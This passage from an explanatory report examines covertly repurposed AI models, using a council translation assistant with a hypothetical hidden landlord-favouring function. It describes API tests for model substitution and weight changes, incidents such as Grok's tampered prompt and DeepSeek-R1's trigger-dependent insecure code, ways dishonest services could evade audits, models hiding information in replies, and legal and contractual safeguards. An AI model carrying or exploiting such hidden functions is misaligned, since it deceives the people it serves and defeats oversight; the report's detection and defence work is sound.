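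| Cloud company | Stored files, prompts, outputs and network traffic | Replaced files, edited prompts, data going to an unknown address | Wants to protect its machines, but earns nothing by reading translations |
| Council managers | The approved prompt, complaints, and any files and logs the contract provides | Edited prompts, a pattern in the complaints | Answer for the assistant, but a discovery would embarrass them |
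| Housing officers | English translations and the flats they visit | Softened complaints | Want to get repairs right, but have little time |
| Residents | Their own letters, the replies, and whether anyone comes | A bad outcome, but seldom its cause | Have the most to lose |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Depends on the access | Earns a fee for looking, but may want the council to hire it again |

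The parties best placed to notice have the least reason to check. The cloud company could compare every letter with its translation, but the council pays it to keep the machines running and would rightly object if the company's staff read residents' mail. A resident knows that her ceiling is coming down and that nobody has come to fix it, but she may not be able to read the English version of her letter, and because councils are often slow, the delay may not seem suspicious.

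Housing officers see both the translated letter and the actual damage, a comparison that no test of the model provides. Suppose they record after each visit whether the damage was worse than the letter suggested, and it normally is in 20% of visits. If it was worse in seven of ten visits to one landlord's flats, the probability of a result at least that extreme by chance is about 1 in 1,160. The explanation could be innocent, since tenants who fear their landlord may understate the damage. But the figure would justify having a person retranslate those ten letters, which would settle the matter in an afternoon. The council only has to keep the records and sort them by landlord.

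If the council itself is profiling residents, almost nobody listed in the table can tell. The contractor and the cloud company might notice unusual instructions in the logs, but they work for the council. The person most likely to reveal the profiling is a staff member who receives the list of names and objects to it.

### Testing a service from outside

A customer who can only send text and read replies can still test whether a service runs the model its provider promised, or the same one as last month. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) use the term "model substitution" in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* for a provider covertly using a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. Providers usually do this to save money, but they may also move requests to another model when the first is overloaded.

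Customers can go a long time without noticing that a service has substituted a different model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in places where the developers don't sell them. They found 17 of these services used in 187 research papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. They then tested 24 offerings from three of the services, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through the shadow APIs. Zhang and colleagues don't claim to know what the operators intended. Customers who don't notice a cheaper model are also unlikely to notice one with a hidden function.

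**Comparing favourite answers.** Language models are bad at choosing at random. Each has favourite numbers, letters and colours, and the favourites differ between models. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, turned this into a test. They put five multiple-choice questions to the official service 1,000 times each, then to the suspect service 50 times each. For each question they computed

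χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² ÷ expected count

where the sum runs over both services and all answers, and the expected counts are those that would result if both services had the same favourites. The test combines the five results and flags the service if a difference this large would occur less than 5% of the time by chance.

Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 models as another. For the four advertised models whose costs they examined, the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time and cost $0.003 to $0.048 per audit. With a 5% threshold, daily audits of an honest service would still produce about 18 false alarms a year. A dishonest service might also recognise the test questions and send only those to the advertised model.

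**Catching a partial swap.** A provider can save money by swapping the model for only some requests. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for this that works if the tester has the advertised model's weights. It scores every reply as

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) ÷ √variance

A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability under the advertised model. The test calculates the expected surprise and its variance for text that the model itself would write, and counts a reply as odd if its z-score is above 3. Honest providers use different randomness settings, so the test first finds the setting that best fits the whole batch. It then flags the service if more than five to eight of 200 replies are odd, with the threshold depending on the model and reply length.

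Charges for each 200-request audit came to less than $0.16. On 26 honest services, the false alarm rate was never above 6.9%. When one reply in ten came from a substitute, the test caught at least 69% of cases in 13 of 16 settings. The hardest substitute to catch was the advertised model's previous release, which the test almost never caught in one setting, even with 400 requests. One service that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. Those failures are false alarms for someone checking the model's identity, but they would be useful to the council because an added instruction is one of the changes it wants to know about.

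**Watching for changes.** The council cares more about whether the model is still the version it approved than about whether it has a famous name. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely first token of the reply. At the lowest randomness setting, the model sometimes starts with one and sometimes with the other. Even a slight change to the weights tends to break the tie, and the model then returns the same token every time.

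Their monitor sends five such prompts three times each. If each prompt has two equally likely answers, an unchanged model has a 1/4 chance of giving three identical answers to one prompt, and a (1/4)⁵ chance, or about 1 in 1,000, of doing so for all five. The researchers monitored 53 commercial services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One provider confirmed in its public list of changes that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 a year per service.

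A cheaper method works only if the service reveals its token probabilities, as 23% of the services tested on one large marketplace did. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, an earlier paper by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), describes a monitor that repeatedly sends the letter "x" and compares the average probabilities of the first token of the reply over time. It can detect a single step of further training and costs about $0.14 a year. In more than four months of hourly checks on 189 services, it found 37 suspected changes. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

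Like Bulut's output comparison, these monitors can detect an added backdoor without sending its trigger, although a very selective edit like Lazarus might not shift the probabilities enough to be detected. Adapters are also harder to detect than full fine-tunes. In one small model, a single training step with an adapter changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of full training.

Monitoring can't distinguish a malicious adapter from a new type of processor, and it can detect only changes made after the first measurement. If the adapter contained the landlord function from the start, the council would be comparing later results with those of an already altered model. The test is still worth a dollar a year, because an unannounced change would give the council a reason to compare the files with the approved copies. To use it this way, the council would need a connection that lets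 it choose its own prompts and the randomness setting, and a contract that obliges the cloud company to announce changes.

### Known cases

| Case | What someone changed | Who noticed | How long it took | Covert repurposing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | The system prompt | Users | Hours | Not quite, because the fault was obvious |
| Malicious files on model hubs | Code stored with the weights | Security researchers | No general figure | Yes, if the model in the file works |
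| DeepSeek-R1's code, 2025 | Perhaps nothing deliberately | A security company | About ten months | Not shown |
| Binance, October 2026 | The use of an internal AI tool, and perhaps the tool itself | Nobody in time to prevent the theft | Months | Only if the attackers altered the tool or diverted its data |

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, also answers users' questions on the social network X. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, it kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, as 404 Media reported in *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). One such reply went to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. According to xAI, someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

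xAI published this explanation on Thursday night, the day after the incident, according to Gizmodo. It said the change had bypassed its review process for prompts, Bloomberg Law reported in *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It did not say what had happened to the staff involved, Engadget noted in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The Decoder (2025) adds that xAI had blamed an unauthorised change for another incident in February, and has since published Grok's system prompts. Outsiders can now check these for strange instructions, but they have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use.

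The Grok case meets two of the three conditions for covert repurposing. Someone gave the model a lasting second function and, on xAI's account, hid it from the company. The case fails the third condition because Grok visibly stopped doing its declared job, so thousands of people noticed without looking for a problem. If the political answer had appeared only when users asked about South Africa, they might have taken it for the model's ordinary opinion.

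Less obvious faults last longer, even at a company that monitors its own models. Chauvin and colleagues recount an accidental case that nobody was trying to hide. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's replies worse and went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to one model at their peak.

The 2025 research cited in the eight-country guidance found malicious model files on hubs whose own checks had not flagged them. A file that steals passwords when someone loads it meets the definition if it also contains a working model, because the model as people use it then has a concealed second function. That function is in ordinary code, so finding it takes skill in malware analysis rather than in studying weights. Such cases are the best documented, probably because security companies already have the tools to find them and benefit from the publicity.

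**DeepSeek-R1.** The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. Ten months later, CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reported that the model wrote less secure software when its instructions mentioned certain subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. The researchers combined 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer, ran each combination five times, and had another AI model judge the code. On 85 replies that a person had also scored, the judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

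Serious flaws appeared in 19% of the programs when the request didn't describe the customer, and in 27.2% when the customer was an industrial control system in Tibet. With 250 replies for each description, those rates amount to about 48 and 68 flawed programs. A gap this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so three or four of the 120 comparisons could show one even if the descriptions made no difference. Mentions of Falun Gong and Uyghurs also led to significantly less secure code, and this pattern is stronger evidence than the Tibet result alone. The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the whole answer.

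No ordinary customer would have discovered this. A programmer in Tibet would see flaws in about one program in four, compared with one in five for other users. A tester would need about 400 programs from each group to have an 80% chance of establishing the difference.

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It finds it more plausible that training the model to follow the party's values also taught it to associate these names with something bad, which then affected the code it wrote. If so, the flaw is accidental and would become covert repurposing only if someone at DeepSeek knew about it and kept quiet, and there is no evidence of that.

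**Binance.** On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. They had spent months infiltrating its systems, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026). They began with a fake job interview and a tampered developer tool, according to Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026). They controlled engineers' computers for months and used one of Binance's own AI tools to reach the systems that hold customers' money, Radar Digital reports in *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026). Security executive Ori Segal argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that this AI tool was the only new element and that every other step would have worked without AI.

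The developer tool was ordinary software with a hidden function. The AI tool is harder to classify. It fits the definition only if the attackers changed its instructions so that it kept working for them while it served the staff. If they just gave it orders through an engineer's account, they resemble the thief who uses the contractor's password. Binance's loss would have been the same either way. A company that examined only the tool's weights would probably have found nothing wrong.

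### What the lack of a confirmed weight backdoor shows

None of these four cases is a confirmed malicious backdoor in the weights of a widely used model. The organisations that might know of one have made only narrow statements. The TrojAI programme had found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems, and Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus, according to Pogorelec.

The nearest thing to an exception is Banerjee and Aarne's account of the researcher who deliberately gave DeepSeek R1 a way past its guardrails by placing text in public code repositories. If that account is right, an outsider has already put a hidden function into a popular model without touching its files. The function only helped users get around restrictions, which they can often do anyway, so the case is better evidence that outsiders can add hidden functions than that such functions cause harm.

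How reassuring the silence is depends on how likely someone would have been to break it. Let h be the probability, before considering the silence, that a model has a backdoor. Let d be the probability that, if it had one, somebody would have found and reported it by now. The probability of a backdoor, given that nobody has reported one, is

h(1 − d) ÷ (1 − hd)

If h is 5% and d is 90%, the silence lowers the probability to about 0.5%. If d is 10%, the probability falls only to 4.5%.

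The DeepSeek case suggests that d can be low even for a famous model. Anyone could download R1, and the words that affected its code were obvious to try, yet ten months passed before CrowdStrike published its result. A function that depends on an obscure phrase would be much harder to find. People noticed the Grok and Binance cases because of absurd replies and missing money, respectively, but a dormant backdoor produces no such signs.

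Criminals may not have bothered with weights because they have easier methods, as the stolen account behind Miasma and the fake interview at Binance show. That is a good reason to start with a low h, but it would apply even if nobody had ever examined a model.

Years without a finding are therefore some evidence that a popular open-weight base model is safe, because many independent researchers examine it. A lack of outside reports is weaker evidence for a model whose weights only its developer can inspect. Perhaps five people have ever opened the council's adapter, so d is close to zero and the lack of reports is almost no evidence. The council can reasonably choose a popular base model and spend most of its checking budget on the adapter.

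### Limiting the damage when nobody notices

A deployer that can't be sure a model has no hidden function can still limit the harm it could do. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft advises giving agents only the permissions they need, running the code they write in an isolated environment, restricting their outbound network traffic and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. All of these measures are older than language models and can be applied without knowing what the hidden function is.

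In the version of the council's assistant that also files letters, the software could let the model add a translation and suggest a priority, but not close a case. Each task should have its own password or access key, so that the council can cancel one without stopping everything. After the theft, Binance had to rebuild systems and withdraw the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026). This is far easier for an organisation that already knows what each key gives access to.

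A sandbox is a closed-off environment, such as a temporary machine that the software deletes after each job. If an agent has to write and run a program, it can do so there, with copies of only the files the job requires. A malicious program could still spoil that job, but it would find no passwords or other residents' letters. The council's translator never needs to run programs, so the council should remove that ability.

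**Outbound traffic.** The machine that runs the assistant needs to exchange data with the council's server and almost nothing else. A firewall that blocks every other address would stop the harmful commands in Hu et al.'s experiment, because they had to fetch a program from the attacker's server. It would not stop a model from hiding information in its ordinary replies, as the models in Si et al. and Meier et al. did, because the replies have to leave the machine.

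Human approval works only if the officer has few enough cases to check. If the assistant suggests closing 50 of each month's 1,000 cases, an officer who spends five minutes on each can check them all in about four hours. If she has to approve all 1,000, she will soon approve them without reading. She also needs evidence that doesn't come from the assistant, because if she reads only that a ceiling "needs some attention", she may well approve closing the case. The council could pay for a second translation of these 50 letters by an unrelated model or a person.

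Limiting how fast a system can act also helps. The unauthorised withdrawals from Binance continued for nearly four hours, according to Radar Digital, at an average of more than $26 million a minute. At that rate, an automatic halt after ten minutes would have limited the loss to roughly $270 million. The council could similarly suspend the assistant if it suddenly proposed closing 200 cases in a morning.

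None of this would stop the original landlord function. The assistant can soften a complaint while translating it, without special permission, a program, an outside connection or any action that someone has to approve. For protection, the family under the ceiling needs a way to reach the council without the assistant, such as a telephone line for urgent repairs with a human interpreter.

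## Duties to check, disclose and report

The council can set up a telephone line by itself, but it can inspect the adapter only if someone gives it the file. As of December 2026, no AI rule in force in the EU or at federal level in the US requires anyone to search an ordinary translation model for hidden functions. The existing rules mostly determine who is responsible for a model after someone changes it and what a company must report once it knows of a problem. The council has to use its contract to require anything else.

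### When a new purpose makes a new provider

If the council is in Ireland, EU law applies. The EU AI Act places most of its duties on the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and releases it under its own name. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. A translation assistant isn't normally high-risk.

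Under the current text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, someone else becomes the provider of a high-risk system if they:

- put their own name or trademark on it;
- substantially modify it, and it remains high-risk; or
- change the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

A model's purpose can change without any change to its weights, so the rule could cover the council that secretly profiles its residents. If the council uses the translator to pick out people for its benefit fraud team, and residents can lose benefits as a result, the council has probably created a high-risk system and become that system's provider.

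The rule is poorly suited to the hidden landlord function. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that "intended purpose" means the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A contractor that hides a function will not describe it in any of these, so the assistant's documented purpose is still translation. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) adds that the intended purpose of general-purpose models and agents can be hard to discern, which is a problem even without concealment.

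The rule on substantial modification could cover some covert edits. If a cloud administrator secretly alters a system that decides on benefits, the administrator may become its provider, with all of a provider's duties. But nobody who did this would come forward to take on those duties, so the rule can help assign responsibility only after someone else discovers the change.

When a new provider takes over, the first provider must supply it with technical documents, describe known limitations and failures, and give it access for testing. An investigator would want all of this, but the duty doesn't apply if the first provider has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers also have another reason to include such a clause. According to Mayer Brown, draft guidance from the European Commission would treat a system as high-risk if its provider markets it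 as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses. The council should therefore expect to find the clause in its contract and negotiate for access separately.

### A threshold that measures effort

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their own systems. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't settle who is responsible when someone modifies such a model. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) treat the modifier as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the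 original.

A common estimate of the computing involved, in arithmetic operations, is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

If a developer trained a base model with eight billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, the training took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and the threshold is one third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. The contractor might train its adapter on 5,000 old letters, each about 1,000 tokens long with its translation, and go through them three times. That is 15 million tokens and about 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, or one 330,000th of the threshold. A single high-end chip could do the work in about half an hour, for a few dollars. Reaching the threshold in one pass would take five billion letters, which is more than 400,000 years of the council's letters at 1,000 a month.

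The landlord function doesn't change this calculation, because training an adapter to soften complaints takes no more computing than training one without that function. The Lazarus edit to seven neurons changes weights directly, so it would barely count in a measure of training. If the contractor can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the Commission substitutes a fixed figure. For an ordinary model, this is a third of 10²³ operations, which is still about 46,000 times what the adapter needs.

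The threshold therefore measures how much work someone did on a model and reflects very little of what the work achieved. The European Commission could defend it as a way to spare small developers from paperwork, not to catch saboteurs, and its *General FAQ* states that most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold. Lowering the threshold wouldn't expose a dishonest contractor either, because the contractor would leave the landlord out of its documents. A threshold based on effects would be fairer in principle, but someone would have to find the effect before applying it.

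A modifier who crosses the threshold must document the modification, including any new sources of training data. An honest contractor's record would be very useful to the council, but the threshold is so high that the law will almost never require one for an adapter.

The threshold is also only indicative, and the guidelines aren't binding. If someone used little compute to alter a leading model so that agents across Europe obeyed a stranger's commands, the Commission could argue that the systemic risk had changed significantly. This would be much harder to argue for a translation model that describes one landlord too favourably.

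### What applies in December 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act and postponed many of its duties. Most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Article 25 is in the same chapter as those duties, so a council that profiles its residents has about a year before the AI Act treats it as a provider. Data protection law already restricts what the council may do with the letters.

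| Duty | Who has it | Starting date | Does it require a search for hidden functions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document a general-purpose model | Its provider, with exemptions for open models | 2 August 2025 | No |
| Evaluate the model, protect it and report serious incidents | Providers of models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Not by name |
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI | Providers of chatbots and similar systems | 2 August 2026 | No |
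| Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | 11 September 2026 | No |
| Protect high-risk systems against poisoned data and models | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems | Partly |

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers with models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page.

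These duties are of little help to the council because its base model is open-weight. A provider that releases a model under a genuinely free licence doesn't have to write documentation for the companies that build on it, unless the model poses systemic risk. The provider must still publish a summary of its training data. The contractor could learn from the summary that the provider used public code repositories, for example, but not whether anyone had planted something in them.

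Developers of models with systemic risk must test them adversarially, by trying to provoke bad behaviour. This testing could include a search for backdoors, but the Commission's list of duties doesn't mention one. These developers must also report serious incidents, which under the Commission's guidelines include serious cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights. An intruder's changes to the weights would presumably count too, but the developer could report them only if it noticed them.

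Article 15 of the Act comes closest to imposing a duty to search. It will require providers of high-risk systems to take measures against attacks that use poisoned training data or poisoned pre-trained components, including measures to detect them "where appropriate". That phrase can be interpreted in many ways, and the EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were not ready. A provider might be able to comply by checking its suppliers' signatures, or it might have to run something like Microsoft's scanner. The article won't apply to the council's translator while it only translates.

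The EU's **Cyber Resilience Act** covers the security of software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident that affects a product's security. They must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours. They must then send a final report, within 14 days of a fix for a vulnerability or within a month of the fuller notice for an incident. They must also inform affected users. If the Miasma worm had got into Red Hat's packages this October instead of in May, Red Hat would probably have had 24 hours to give its first warning.

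If the contractor sells the assistant as a software product and an intruder replaces the adapter, the contractor would probably have to report that too. A service that runs entirely on someone else's servers may fall outside the law. The larger gap is that the reporting period starts only when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. A contractor that planted the function would therefore have to report itself, while one that never checks would have nothing to report. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must also test their products' security regularly and keep a software bill of materials, which will make a failure to check harder to defend.

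### Voluntary audits in the United States

The main US commitments are voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, have an independent auditor assess these controls, and have a board committee oversee everyone involved. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements.

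On 3 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted a deadline of 31 December 2026 to set up internal safety teams and bring in outside auditors, as Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

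The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the standards for their audits exist. The published commitments concentrate on dangerous capabilities and on models that break into systems they were not meant to access, and don't mention backdoors, poisoned training data or secret loyalties. An auditor could reasonably treat a secret loyalty as a failure of alignment and ask how the company would find one, but whether auditors do so will depend largely on the January standards. Even a thorough audit would cover only the developer's own model, because the firms that fine-tune it afterwards haven't signed any commitments.

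In October, the government's AI task force also told companies to report models that misbehave (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Under an executive order signed in June, federal agencies can examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, but Newsday notes that developers can decline.

NIST's catalogue of attacks describes how poisoned data and altered models can plant backdoors, and it lists defences, including trigger reconstruction and inspection of the weights. The catalogue is federal guidance, which companies don't have to follow. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told a centre within NIST to assess foreign adversaries' AI systems for possible backdoors. That instruction applies to a government body and to other countries' models, so it wouldn't lead anyone to examine an adapter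 that an American contractor made for an American city.

### A developer's power over a model in use

A customer may also worry about what a supplier could do to a model later. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is largely about this power, not about any hidden function found in Claude.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the US, but the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the talks failed and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The designation restricts the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors doing Pentagon work.

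The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The concern is that a supplier might one day act on its objections to some military uses by changing how the model behaves.

Anthropic argued that the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's authority. In its latest petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company objects that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over every contractor, without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also says the Secretary did not give the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

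The courts have disagreed, partly because the department used two separate laws. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for the designation (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026), published on 20 November while that request was still open, predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

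The government's concern about evidence is reasonable, because testing cannot prove that a model has no hidden function, and a military customer that waits for proof of bad motive may get it too late. But every company that hosts or updates a model has the same power over it, including companies that accept all of the Pentagon's terms. If that power alone were enough to exclude a supplier, almost every supplier would be excluded. Anthropic also told the customer openly about its two limits, so they were not hidden functions.

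A customer can stop any supplier from changing its model remotely by running a fixed copy on its own machines, checking the file's hash and testing each update before installing it. This doesn't protect against anything already in the weights, and it delays improvements. The council could do this too, with an open-weight model and a modest server.

### What a buyer can put in the contract

The AI Act already relies on contracts for high-risk systems. Article 25 requires the provider of such a system and the suppliers of its parts to specify in writing what information, technical access and help the provider will get. The exemption for suppliers of free, open-source tools doesn't cover general-purpose models, but a contractor that downloads a free model is unlikely to get its developer to sign a contract. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts. A council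 can ask for similar terms for a system that isn't high-risk.

| Term | What it gives the council | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| The exact base model, the uncompressed adapter as a separate file, and their hashes | A weight comparison now or years later | Developers of closed models will refuse to hand over weights |
| A written statement of what the training changed, what it should not have changed, and what data went into it | Something to judge a suspicious result against | A few hours' work |
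| Access for an auditor to the weights, token probabilities and training data | Tests that go beyond asking questions | Cost and trade secrets |
| Notice of every update, including changes to the prompt, with time to test it | A chance to find a change before residents do | Delay to urgent repairs |
| A declaration of any ties to local landlords, builders or councillors | A list of names to try in test letters | Some intrusion on the contractor's staff |

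Most of these duties take little work. A contractor that keeps proper records can write the statement in an afternoon. Requiring notice of updates need not delay security fixes if the contract lets the contractor install them immediately and report them within a day.

The audit is the expensive item. If, for illustration, the assistant costs €60,000 a year and an audit costs €12,000, an annual audit would add a fifth to the price. Even well-equipped auditors often miss a hidden aim. The council would do better to buy the right to an audit and use it only when something looks wrong, such as an unannounced change or a run of flats in worse condition than expected from the letters. It could also share the cost of examining a popular base model. Ten councils using the same model would pay €1,200 each, but each would still need its own adapter checked.

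Trade secrecy is a weak objection to handing over the adapter. The contractor trained it on the council's letters with the council's money, and the base model is public. The contractor may reasonably want to protect other customers' letters or its method of preparing data, but an auditor can inspect the adapter under a confidentiality agreement that covers both.

The objection is much stronger for a closed model, whose weights may be worth billions to its developer. The developer could still let an independent auditor examine the model on the developer's machines, or deposit a copy with a neutral third party that opens it only in a dispute. At least it could give the council the file's hash, which reveals nothing about the weights but prevents the developer from later passing off a cleaner file as the original. A single council is unlikely to win such terms from a large developer, but a national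 purchasing body might. A council that can't get them can choose an open-weight model instead.

The contract should also require the contractor to report any undisclosed function within, say, 72 hours of discovering it, whether or not anyone planted it. A contractor that finds its adapter has accidentally learned to soften complaints will be tempted to keep quiet if reporting the fault means losing the customer. The council can reduce this temptation by promising that a contractor that promptly reports an accidental fault will only have to repair it at its own expense, but one that stays silent will lose the contract.
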